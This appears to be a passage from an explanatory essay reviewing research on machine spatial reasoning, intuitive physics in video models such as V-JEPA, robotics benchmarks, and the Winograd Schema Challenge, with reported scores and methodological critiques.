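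Scores have risen fastest on MindCube, a benchmark introduced in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Each question shows a few photographs of the same objects from different positions, then asks about something outside the current view, such as what would be in front of you if you turned left and walked forward. Guessing scores about 32%. On a balanced subset of 1,050 questions, people score about 95% and GPT-5 about 56%, calculated from the adjusted scores reported by Cai and colleagues. A year later, *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on that subset. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 84.19%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.90%, and Tencent's Hy4 scored 90.57%.

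MindCube has been public since 2025 and includes training data, so some of this gain may come from training on it. The same models did much worse on ViewSpatial, scoring between 54% and 58% on questions about where things are from the viewpoint of the camera or of a person in the picture. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) also found that the gap between people and machines was widest on questions about perspective, at 51 points. Judging depth is no longer the weak spot. On the 500 questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 91.57% of the depth questions and 92.77% of the relative position questions, but only 27.38% of the distance questions.

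The largest recent gap comes from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*. Each of their 1,000 questions shows four views of a computer-generated room. Three show the same room, and the fourth shows it after one change. The task is to find the odd view. People managed 83.3%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, 39.7%. The result depends heavily on what changed:

| Change to the room | People (%) | GPT-6 Astra Pro (%) |
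|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 97.0 | 92.1 |
| An object replaced or recoloured | 97.0 | 83.2 |
| The room mirrored | 95.1 | 64.4 |
| An object removed | 98.0 | 61.4 |
| An object moved | 71.6 | 27.2 |
| An object rotated | 76.0 | 7.2 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 7.2% means that something drew the model to the wrong view. The questions contain decoys, which are unchanged views where something appears to have changed. For example, a basketball may be missing from the decoy because it is outside the frame, and from the changed view because someone removed it. When the researchers replaced the decoy with a clear frontal view in 100 trial questions, Astra Pro found every removed or swapped object.

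Cao and colleagues tested five other models before settling on this design, and what they learned shaped the decoys. The 39.7% is good evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often Astra misunderstands ordinary rooms. The human figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it comes from ten people the researchers knew, each of whom answered only some of the questions.

One of their experiments suggests that the weakness lies partly in working out where the cameras were. On 100 questions, Astra Pro scored 40% with advice on how to compare the views, and 61% with the same advice plus the exact position and direction of each camera. For moved objects, the score rose from 20% to 70%. This fits the arithmetic of the two cars, because a shift in the image can come from the camera or the object, and a model can't determine which without working out where the cameras were.

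### Networks that learn geometry

Other neural networks do recover camera positions from photographs, including one called VGGT, which Bonnen and colleagues studied. VGGT is trained on sets of photographs that show the same scene from different places. From each set, it learns to predict where the cameras were and how far away each pixel is, with a confidence for each depth. Its designers did not build in the formulas for size and shift or any notion of an object.

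The researchers then gave VGGT a test on which people had outperformed earlier vision networks. Each trial shows two views of one object and one view of a different object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. Some objects are chairs and tables, while others are abstract shapes. VGGT had no training on the task, so the researchers fed it the pictures in pairs and measured how confident its predictions were. They counted the picture with the least confident predictions across its pairings as VGGT's answer.

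The neural network VGGT scored 83.0 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), and more than 300 people averaged 78.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The trials that were difficult for the network were also difficult for people, who were right 63.0% of the time where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% where it was most confident.

DINOv2, a network trained on single images, scored 28.5. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so most of the difference should come from learning to relate several views. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers read DINOv2's answers from the similarity of its internal values, and another method might have given a higher score.

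This is strong evidence against the method premise as it applies to recognising an object from a new side. VGGT is a general-purpose design trained by gradient descent. It departs from usual practice mainly in having depths and camera positions in its training data. A child gets comparable signals from having two eyes and moving about, though she isn't given the correct distance of every point. Bonnen and colleagues did not test VGGT on imagining other viewpoints or navigating a house.

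### How the geometry gets lost before the answer

A system can represent a layout correctly and still give the wrong answer, because spatial questions often involve a viewpoint that no picture shows. Suppose a network has stored the position of a mug on a table as 1 metre to the left of the camera's line of sight, or x = −1. For a person facing the camera from the far side of the table, left and right are reversed, so the mug is on the right, at x = +1. If the network skips this conversion, it will wrongly answer "left" when asked where the mug is from that person's viewpoint.

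Fu and colleagues used probes to look for this in small open models, mainly versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights. One probe read the positions of two objects from the network's internal values. When the researchers calculated the turn to the new viewpoint themselves, these positions gave the correct relation in 95.14% of cases. If the network had done the turning, the relation as seen from the new viewpoint should also have appeared in its internal values. The researchers found it in only 33.44% of cases at the model's first mention of the objects and 47.15% at its last.

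A second probe tested whether the model had combined several photographs into one scene. The probe could recover 60.62% of the points in the first photograph from the internal values of the basic Qwen3.5 model, but only 11.23% of the points in the others when it had to place them in the same space. Further training on spatial questions raised MindCube scores from 46% to 77%, but the share of points recovered from the other photographs rose only to 16.02%. Most of the improvement in scores must therefore have come from something other than a better internal map.

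Even a correct map may not help. When Wang and colleagues replaced the photographs with an accurate written map of the objects and cameras, a small model's accuracy on MindCube questions fell from 37.81% to 32.00%.

In 2024, the difficulty was partly in interpreting pictures. SPACE presents many of its problems both as pictures and as grids of typed characters. On problems that required taking another viewpoint, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 28.0% with pictures, which is close to guessing, and 67.5% with characters, compared with 75.0% for people on the typed version. GPT-4V could often work out the change of viewpoint once it had the layout. So different models fail at different steps, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

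To supply what was missing, Fu and colleagues then added a few extra tokens to the model's input and trained them to hold the positions of everything in all the photographs. The model produced these tokens again each time its reasoning moved to a new viewpoint. The probes now recovered 65.11% of the points in the other photographs, and the 4-billion-weight model's score on MindCube rose from 46.29% to 88.00%. The model also used the new tokens. Replacing the latest ones with those from before the change of viewpoint altered 9.05% of its answers, while a random disturbance of the same size altered 1.62%.

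Some of the training questions came from MindCube's own training set, which inflates the model's result on that benchmark. On ViewSpatial, which supplied no training questions, the model improved from 41.58% to 54.27%. That is close to the leading general models, but it does not solve the task.

Training also helped on the odd-view test. An older Qwen model trained on 700 of the questions improved from 21.89% to 41.79% on rooms it had not seen. Its vision encoder stayed fixed during training, so the encoder must already have been passing on much of the necessary detail. But much of what the model learned was fragile. When the researchers changed the order of the four pictures, it answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in every order.

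These are small changes to current methods, and they have produced real but partial gains. The probes provide no direct evidence about the largest commercial models, whose internal values outsiders can't inspect.

### Robots in kitchens and factories

A robot has to act on its spatial knowledge instead of choosing from four options. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which are single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026*, gives the examples of Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.6, which fold laundry on different kinds of robot without separate training for each.

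According to the survey's highlights, robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". But the number comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of 1,000 chores drawn from surveys of what people want robots to do. The best team in its 2025 competition completed 12.4% of the tasks and scored about 26% with partial credit. On RLBench, also a simulation, the best method reached 89.4%. RLBench has 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, with 100 training demonstrations for each.

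The length of the chores explains some of this difference. If a chore has ten steps and the first mistake ends it, a robot that gets each step right 81% of the time finishes only 0.81¹⁰, or 12%, of its chores. But it would still complete about 37% of the steps on average. The competition winner's partial credit was lower than that, so the winner must have made little progress on many of the chores.

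Evidence from actual workplaces is thinner. Figure AI's humanoid robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. It repeated one job in a fixed place, and the number of parts doesn't show how often it failed or needed help. Stanford HAI describes vision-language-action models as still at the research stage, with a wide gap between controlled settings and the real world. Its survey includes no success rates from unfamiliar homes.

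Poor spatial understanding does not explain all of this. A robot may locate a plate to the millimetre and still drop it. Stanford HAI names data as the biggest constraint, because every example requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation, whereas text is plentiful. Driverless cars have done far better. They must also judge distances and predict movement, but they don't have to pick anything up. By late 2025, Waymo's cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, mostly in good weather and with people on call to take over remotely.

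### Is spatial intelligence the missing part?

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and a co-author of both VSI-Bench and MindCube, is the best-known advocate of the view that spatial intelligence is what AI lacks. According to MindCube, this ability matters because a system that is to act in the world, and not just describe pictures, constantly has to reason about things it can't see. VSI-Bench adds that robots and cars depend on this ability, which has lagged behind models' progress in language. Cai and colleagues call spatial intelligence indispensable for artificial general intelligence, since a machine with a body could not fully operate in its surroundings without it.

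The critics' own results are the best evidence against the claim that other kinds of thinking must wait until machines understand space. Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe that spatial ability is considered a prerequisite for higher cognition in animals, and that no known animal combines advanced skill in some kinds of higher thinking with such profound failure at basic spatial tasks. The models of 2024 did combine them, so their ability to solve mathematical problems did not depend on being able to find their way around a building. Li's case still holds for a machine that cooks in a stranger's kitchen, which does need that spatial ability.

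## Expecting objects to behave like objects

A cook in a stranger's kitchen also has to know what the things around her will do. If she slides a pan behind the kettle, the pan is still there, it keeps its shape, and the worktop goes on holding it up. These are the expectations of intuitive physics, and researchers who test machines have borrowed the psychologists' list of principles. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define the main ones roughly like this:

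- Permanence: objects don't appear from nothing or vanish, and they go on existing while something hides them.
- Continuity: objects move along connected paths and don't jump from one place to another.
- Solidity: objects can't overlap or pass through each other.
- Constancy: objects don't change shape or colour by themselves.

They also test gravity, support, inertia and collision. None of these principles involves numbers. Someone can know that a dropped cup will fall without knowing how fast it will be going when it lands.

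### The drawbridge experiment

A five-month-old can't answer questions about hidden objects, so psychologists measure how long infants look at things. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, a 1985 paper by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, describes a famous experiment of this kind. A screen lay flat on a table and swung up and over, like a drawbridge, until it lay flat on the other side. The infants watched this until they got bored. Then the experimenters put a box in the screen's path, and the rising screen hid the box from view. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over as if the box were gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already got bored with that movement. The researchers concluded that the infants expected the box to still be there and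 the screen not to pass through it. The test with a board and a glass of water, described earlier, works in the same way.

Psychologists still argue about what looking time shows. The full swing contains more movement than the interrupted one, and infants may just like watching things move. Letting them get bored with the swing first makes this explanation less likely, but an infant who isn't quite bored yet may look at it because it is familiar. Total looking time also doesn't show where or when the infant reacted. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites two experiments that illustrate this. In one, infants' looking at a particular region revealed a reaction that their total looking time did not. In the other, tracking pupil size over time revealed changes that an average would have hidden. In tests on neural networks, too, movement can offer a rival explanation for the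 results, and averages can hide detail.

### Turning prediction error into surprise

To run a violation-of-expectation test on a machine, researchers need a substitute for looking time. They use the error of a network that predicts video. The best-known such network is V-JEPA, which Meta built on Yann LeCun's idea that a model should predict an abstract description of the next moment and not its pixels. Its training repeats these steps, which Garrido and colleagues describe:

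1. Software takes a clip of three seconds or less, with 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. It cuts the clip into 1,568 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels in size and two frames long.
2. It hides large blocks of the picture, in the same places in every frame.
3. A network called the context encoder turns the visible patches into representations, which are lists of numbers.
4. A second network, the target encoder, does the same for the complete clip.
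5. A third network, the predictor, receives the context encoder's output and produces a guess at the target encoder's representation of the hidden patches.
6. The loss is the distance between the guess and the target. Gradient descent adjusts the predictor and the context encoder to make it smaller.
7. The target encoder then moves slightly towards the context encoder. Early in training, each of its weights becomes 0.998 times its old value plus 0.002 times the matching weight of the context encoder.

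If gradient descent could change both encoders freely, it could bring the loss to zero by making them output the same numbers for every video. The slow update in the last step helps prevent this. Because the target is a representation rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flutter of leaves behind a rolling ball.

The test itself involves no more training. The network receives the first few frames of a video and predicts the representation ẑ of the frames that follow. The encoder then processes the frames that really do follow, which gives z. The surprise at time t is the distance between the two:

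Sₜ = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the observed ones. Averaging Sₜ over the video gives its total surprise. "Surprise" is only a name for this number and doesn't imply that the network feels anything. The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher total, so guessing scores 50%.

Comparing videos within a pair is essential because a violation changes the error very little. On one set of videos about permanence, the error was on average 0.0078 higher for the impossible video than for its possible partner. The standard deviation of the error among the possible videos was 0.0157, about twice that difference. A busy scene with no violation can therefore produce a larger error than a plain one in which a ball disappears.

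### V-JEPA's first results

Garrido and colleagues used three sets of videos. On IntPhys, which has simple computer-generated scenes such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right. It got 66% on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel, which consists of real filmed scenes. Neither VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, nor the multimodal models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered in words when asked which video was impossible, did much better than networks with random weights. On a private part of IntPhys, V-JEPA did as well as or better than ordinary people on every principle.

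The network needed surprisingly little variety in its training data. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video got more than 70% of the pairs right on every IntPhys principle, although it processed those hours repeatedly, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video.

However, V-JEPA did not learn all the principles. A smaller version did much better than untrained networks on permanence, continuity and shape constancy, but not significantly better on colour constancy, solidity or collision. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects do not interact often enough in the training videos, or that a system may have to move objects itself to learn what happens when they meet. The low InfLevel score is partly due to V-JEPA handling only three or four seconds of video at a time, since the scenes on gravity and solidity make sense only to a viewer who has seen an introduction showing the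 objects.

The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several numbers of starting frames for each principle and reported the best result. With a fixed number of frames, the scores fell, though V-JEPA stayed above chance.

Even so, the 98% result seriously challenged the view that a machine needs built-in knowledge of objects. Lake and colleagues had doubted that ordinary training would produce their "start-up software", but a general-purpose network seemed to have learned some of it from instructional videos and similar clips.

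### IntPhys 2

IntPhys had become too easy for V-JEPA, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with a video-game engine. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, set in realistic surroundings with shadows and clutter. In many of them the camera moves so that an object goes out of view, as it does when a person looks away and back.

Each scene comes as four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick obstacle is in the way, the ball should bounce off, and rolling straight through is impossible. If there is no obstacle, the ball should roll straight on, and swerving is impossible. Each motion is therefore possible in one video and impossible in another, so a model that always gives the same motion the higher error scores 50%.

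On the part of the test whose answers Meta keeps private, nearly every model was close to guessing:

| Model | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, private part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | 85.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 53.2 |
| People | not given | 92.4 |

With 344 videos, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.7 points, and larger if we account for the videos coming in matched sets. So even the best result, V-JEPA 2's 56.4%, is barely distinguishable from chance. The human score is a majority vote of three people per video, so a single viewer would probably do a little worse, but this can't explain a gap of 36 points.

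It is less clear why V-JEPA failed. The videos are longer than the clips it can process at once, and objects stay hidden for longer than in IntPhys, so a network may fail because it no longer has information about a hidden object, even if it has learned how objects behave. Visual complexity alone doesn't seem to be the reason, since V-JEPA scored only 52% on the subset with plain surroundings and brightly coloured shapes.

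The multimodal models in the table have had several successors. Meta's *Leaderboard* accepts results from newer models and scores them on the same 344 videos, on which humans score 92.44%. Because nobody outside Meta has the answers, contamination would be an unlikely explanation for a high score. Until a leading model from late 2026 has an independently checked score there, the table shows a weakness only in the models of 2025.

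### A falling ball, with and without a platform

The surprise measure itself came under scrutiny in the autumn of 2026. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on a scene that separates how a ball moves from whether it may move that way. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. It then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. The model received the first 12 frames and predicted the other 36. The researchers rendered 256 versions of the scene and found the same pattern on average:

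| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not there was anything for it to stop on. Testing only the opening would have suggested that the model understands support, while testing only the platform would have suggested that it expects objects to pass through solid surfaces. The error may have been lower when the ball kept falling because the ball soon left only an empty background, which is easy to predict.

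Hristov and colleagues also tried to use the error to detect impossible videos, classing a video as impossible if its error exceeded a threshold chosen on separate scenes. This method was right 53.9% of the time and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform. In another experiment, on a smaller version of the model, they replaced a clip with one of its frames repeated. This raised the average error, even though a video in which nothing happens should be the least surprising. Tinting a whole clip a different colour lowered the error.

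This is the old objection to looking time in a new setting, and here it was correct. It does not explain all of V-JEPA's success, though. The scenes in IntPhys also come in sets of four, so a model whose error depended only on the type of movement would have scored about 50% there, not 98%. Garrido and colleagues had also found V-JEPA no better than untrained networks at solidity, the principle the platform tests. Their result on support looks more doubtful now. V-JEPA scored 98.1% on it in GRASP, where an impossible video may show an object that has stopped in mid-air, so the model may have been responding to the stop rather than the lack of support.

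A network can also contain information that its prediction error doesn't reflect. Hristov and colleagues trained a probe on V-JEPA 2's representations to sort IntPhys 2 videos into possible and impossible, and it got 57.9% right on new scenes. The same kind of probe, trained to recognise which of four visual treatments a video had received, got 97.7%. The representations therefore contain some information about physical possibility, but little that a simple classifier can find.

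### A ball that goes out of sight

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, avoided the problem of total error by examining only what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the place where a hidden object should be. They rendered a ball moving across a textured background. From a certain frame on, they hid the strip along the ball's path from the predictor, which filled it in from the rest of the video. They compared the predictor's output with the encoder's representations of two complete versions of the scene, one where the ball carried on and one where it vanished. If the output was closer to the version with the ball, they counted the ball as "present".

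In the version of V-JEPA 2 that they studied most closely, the ball was present in 92% of scenes immediately after it went out of sight. At the next step, 0.27 seconds later, it was present in none. A ball that had stopped before it disappeared did better, and was present in 41% of scenes on average from half a second on, but copying the last visible frames would have given 97% or more. Smaller and larger versions of the model were no better overall.

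The information missing from the predictor's output was present in the encoder's. When a box closed over the ball and moved on, a probe could tell from the encoder's representation of the box whether the ball was inside. It was right 91 to 100% of the time for the whole 3.5 seconds after the event. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so it can relate the closed box to the earlier frames in which the ball was visible. The same probe found the ball in only 2% of scenes when applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box had closed.

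V-JEPA 2 may do a little better in conditions closer to its training, when software hides about 90% of the picture. In this test, the model could see everything except one strip, which makes it easy to fill the gap with more background. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest, the version of the model they had studied most closely kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. Even when the ball was lost, a trace of it remained in the predictor's output, but it was too weak to bring the output closer to the version with the ball.

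The researchers then trained the predictor for another 3,000 steps on computer-generated scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. V-JEPA's original training had taken tens of thousands of steps. Before the extra training, the predictor's output for the opened box contained the ball in at most 5% of scenes if the box had moved. Afterwards it contained the ball in 100% of them, even when the box had been shut for almost three seconds, and it almost never contained a ball when the box had always been empty. Over backgrounds from real video, which the extra training had not included, the output contained the ball in 85 to 97% of scenes.

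The predictor's learned expectations were more rigid than a child's. When the last frames of a scene showed that the ball had gone, its output still included the ball for more than a second, whereas a person would have stopped expecting it. The model had more trouble with real hands. When a hand closed over a coin, even the encoder lost most of the information about the coin. Training the encoder as well corrected this on the few test clips available, but the model's IntPhys score then fell to about 30%, well below chance.

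A model can improve on IntPhys for reasons that have nothing to do with hidden objects. Training V-JEPA 2 on boxes with hidden contents raised its score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training on similar scenes without hidden contents raised it to 94.3%, and training on scenes in which nothing moved raised it to 93.8%. Even scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame, violating every principle of intuitive physics, raised it to 88.7%. The size of these effects depended on how the researchers averaged the surprise, and they could not reproduce the published scores under Garrido and colleagues' main scoring rule, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much of V-JEPA's 98% came from causes unrelated to hidden objects.

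### Models trained on what infants see

Xu and Cai asked whether the surprise occurs in the right place. They marked the patches and frames in which each violation becomes visible, and compared the error there with the error over the whole video. One of their models was a small V-JEPA trained on BabyView, about 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. Another group had trained a second one on SAYCam, 472 hours of similar recordings of three children.

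The two ways of scoring an early version of the BabyView model disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). Only the local error was right on 24 of these, and only the total error on the other 19. Both were right on 47 pairs and wrong on 60. By either method the model was right on fewer than half of the pairs, so it had not yet learned anything useful about these events. With more training, the error became more concentrated at the violation, but accuracy improved only modestly.

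The SAYCam model shows why the location of the error matters. On one set of videos about continuity, it got about 80% right when scored by total error but 54% when scored by local error. Most of its apparent understanding came from parts of the picture where nothing impossible was happening. V-JEPA's largest original version instead improved, from 68% by total error to 73% by local error. Some models do score well for good reasons, but we can't identify them from total error alone.

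The networks trained on a child's view of the world were small, and their training was brief by current standards. The SAYCam model processed about 260 hours of video in total. These results therefore don't show that a child's view is too poor to learn from.

### Multimodal models and measured quantities

Multimodal models can answer questions about whether a video is possible, so the problems with prediction error don't apply to them. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) found that three leading families of open models scored at most 54% on GRASP, where people score about 80%, and at most 52% on IntPhys 2. When a ball rolled up a plank without slowing down, the models' descriptions of the video left this out or included things that had not happened. Yet one of the models, Qwen 2.5 VL, scored 99.7% on GRASP's questions about colours, shapes and simple movements.

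On GRASP, probes suggested that the vision encoder captured signs of whether an event was possible but that the language model failed to use them. This resembles what Fu and colleagues found about spatial layouts. On IntPhys 2, however, the probes performed at chance everywhere, so the vision encoder apparently did not capture this information. The models also received only one frame per second, which can easily miss the moment an object vanishes.

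Some newer models look much better on numerical questions. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a video and one fact, such as the diameter of a billiard ball, and asks for another quantity, such as a ball's speed. For example, if a ball with a diameter of 57.4 mm is 41 pixels wide, one pixel stands for 1.4 mm, so a ball that moves 500 pixels in a second is travelling at 70 cm per second. Answers earn partial credit by the same rule as on VSI-Bench. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 53.1 and people scored 55.6.

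That is almost a tie, but the model didn't earn its score entirely by measuring. When the researchers removed the video from a set of questions, ChatGPT-5.1's score fell only from 56.1 to 39.0, so it evidently earned a good part of its credit by knowing how fast such things usually go. The older ChatGPT-5 did better without the video, scoring 50.8 against 34.2 with it. The researchers then kept the video and changed the fact given in the text. If the text says that the billiard ball is ten times as wide, the correct speed is ten times as high too. On such questions ChatGPT-5.1 scored 15.4, mainly because its answers stayed close to realistic values. For falling objects, it often gave an acceleration close to that of gravity on Earth, whatever the video showed.

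A person told that a billiard ball is half a metre wide might also hesitate, and the published results for the altered questions include no human score. The test without video is more damaging, because it shows how far general knowledge can replace watching the video. A poor estimate of speed is not a failure of intuitive physics in the sense used here, because most adults who know that a ball can't pass through a wall would still struggle to say how fast it was rolling.

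### Physics in generated video

Video generators have to produce objects that behave properly, or at least appear to. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having generators continue real recordings. The test, Physics-IQ, uses 396 videos of events such as liquids flowing and solid objects colliding (INSAIT, *New benchmark Physics-IQ challenges AI video models understanding of the physical world*). The generator gets the first three seconds of a recording and has to supply the next five. The researchers filmed each scene twice because even real events don't repeat exactly, and the difference between the two recordings shows how close a prediction can reasonably come.

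The project's page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, lists 29.5% as the best score at launch, achieved by Google's VideoPoet. Videos that looked realistic were often physically wrong. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the test, changed more than half of the samples and a third of the prompts. The highest score among six newer generators was 34.8, for Grok Video. The scoring also changed, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress exactly, but a large improvement seems unlikely.

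Grok Video's Physics-IQ score includes 52.7 for where in the picture things moved, but only 21.4 when the movement also had to happen at the right time. Physics-IQ is a very demanding test of prediction, and even a person with good intuitive physics could not draw the next five seconds of a splash. Its results show that video generators are poor simulators. Showing that they lack a six-month-old's expectations would require looking for impossible events in their output, such as objects that vanish or merge.

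The much more optimistic *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, argues that the video generator Veo 3 can solve many visual problems it wasn't trained for, such as outlining objects or finding a way through a maze. The user supplies a picture and an instruction, and the solution appears in the generated video. If this ability grew with scale, it might do for vision what language models did for text. Later tests have been less encouraging. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning* reports on a comparison in which fifteen trained people rated the reasoning in videos from eight models, and on a second study in which Veo 3's successor, Veo 3.1, and OpenAI's Sora 2 fell well short. Solving a maze occasionally shows that the ability can appear without special training, but a reliable system has to solve mazes nearly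 every time.

### Can training supply the expectations?

The lack premise is true of the video models whose internals researchers have been able to examine. V-JEPA 2 does not reliably predict that a moving ball still exists when it is hidden behind a screen for half a second, and infants do far better. The evidence on the largest commercial models is older and comes only from their answers. Most of it concerns models that GPT-6 Astra and its rivals have replaced, and scores on related spatial tests have risen steeply since then.

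These experiments weaken the method premise. V-JEPA learned object permanence without an engineer building it in. Its successor lacked most of it, but brief training on artificial boxes supplied a crude version. Xie and Alanwar also got more than a second of persistence for moving objects without using boxes, by continuing the ordinary training on natural video for 16,000 steps. The encoder already held the relevant information, but the earlier training had not required the predictor to use it, so the problem was not a missing kind of representation.

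Critics can still point to poor transfer from one task to the next. Motamed and colleagues suspected that video models do badly because they only watch and never act. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this idea on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights. In one task, the model was shown a tower of blocks with the top one out of place and had to give the distance to move it. Reinforcement learning rewarded moves that made the tower stable. After 10,000 training steps, the model scored 19.999 out of a possible 20. The researchers then put the stray block on the floor beside the tower and asked for the same sideways movement, and the model scored −0.15. A model trained on examples of correct answers, without trial and error, did equally well on the first task and equally badly on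 the second.

Each attempt consisted of a single move, and the training changed only a small set of added weights, so this was a very limited form of play. A child learns different things from stacking, dropping, chewing and sitting on the same blocks. A broader mixture of tasks might give a network the same advantage, and trying it would need no new method. But so far each added skill has come from training on scenes very like the test. Until training one of these models on boxes also teaches it about hands, the critics have a reasonable case that something more general is missing.

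## Pronouns that need knowledge of the world

People know that a ball can't roll through a solid table, but they know much more than that about everyday life. They know that they should thank someone who helps them, and that a council may refuse to allow a march if it expects trouble. Researchers have mostly tested this wider knowledge through language. Their best-known test grew out of a sentence in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared".

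Grammar leaves both readings open. "They" is plural, and so are both groups, which consist of people who could equally well fear or advocate something. The two versions have the same structure, so no rule about word order can be right about both. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe the knowledge that presumably guides a reader:

- Officials who fear that a group will be violent have a reason to refuse it a permit.
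- A group's own fear of violence is rarely a reason to refuse it one.
- If the group advocates violence, officials have a reason to refuse.
- If the officials themselves advocate violence, that is not a good reason for them to refuse.
- City councils and demonstrators have different typical attitudes to violence.

People apply all this so quickly that they usually don't notice they had a choice to make.

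### Levesque's test

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed using such pairs to test whether a program understands language. Ernest Davis wrote most of the early examples that summer, at a rate of about three an hour. In an expanded version of the proposal from 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain what makes a good pair. Together with the conditions that Kocijan and colleagues later spelled out, the rules are roughly these:

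1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words, such as "feared" and "advocated".
2. Both sentences mention two people, groups or things, and contain a pronoun that could grammatically stand for either.
3. Changing the special word changes what the pronoun refers to.
4. Nobody can find the answer just by asking which of the two the special word could apply to.
5. Nobody can find it by counting which words often appear together.
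6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand.

In one pair that obeys the rules, the first sentence is "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of steel", and the second replaces "steel" with "styrofoam". Balls and tables can both be made of either material, so matching words to objects doesn't help. A reader has to consider what happens when something hard hits something soft. "It" must be the ball in the steel version and the table in the styrofoam version.

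Another pair breaks the fourth rule. In one version, some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, and in the other, because "they" were carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program could answer without using the words "stopped taking". In a subtler failure, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast or, in the other version, so slow. Both vehicles can go fast, but "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text, which could give away the answer. Levesque and colleagues fixed this pair by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

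They called a schema "Google-proof" if it obeyed the rule about counting words, which was meant to exclude programs that search a large body of text to see which candidate appears more often near the special word. They checked some of their own schemas by comparing the number of Google results for different phrases, though they warned that these numbers were unreliable. A "Google-proof" schema was not guaranteed to stay secure once its answer was on the web. The label also covered only "obvious" statistical tests, so a more complicated test might still find the answer.

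The paired sentences also block tricks that ignore the special word, such as always picking the noun nearest the pronoun. A program that did this would choose the table whether the special word was "steel" or "styrofoam", so it would be right about one version and wrong about the other. Because the test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, any such rule has an expected score of exactly 50%. Levesque and colleagues thought 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing, and the arithmetic supports this, since a guesser has only about one chance in 300 of getting 35 or more right.

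Levesque and colleagues offered the schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. They disliked the deception this requires, such as inventing an answer when someone asks how tall it is. They also thought conversation made evasion too easy. In the 1960s the program ELIZA convinced some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, partly because a psychiatrist may say little except to keep the patient talking. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test, judges had five minutes to get past the jokes and small talk. Judges can also disagree about the same conversation, whereas a schema has one right answer and needs no expert to mark it.

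### The argument from the schemas

A simple argument against learning from text is that solving the schemas takes reasoning and knowledge of the world, and programs that learn statistical patterns will fail because they have neither.

Levesque and colleagues were more cautious. They believed that a successful program would need common sense about space, time, emotions and social life, and that the most likely way to provide it was to write that knowledge down in a formal language. But if statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". A later commentary, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), denied that data-driven methods could be serious models of the reasoning needed to resolve pronouns.

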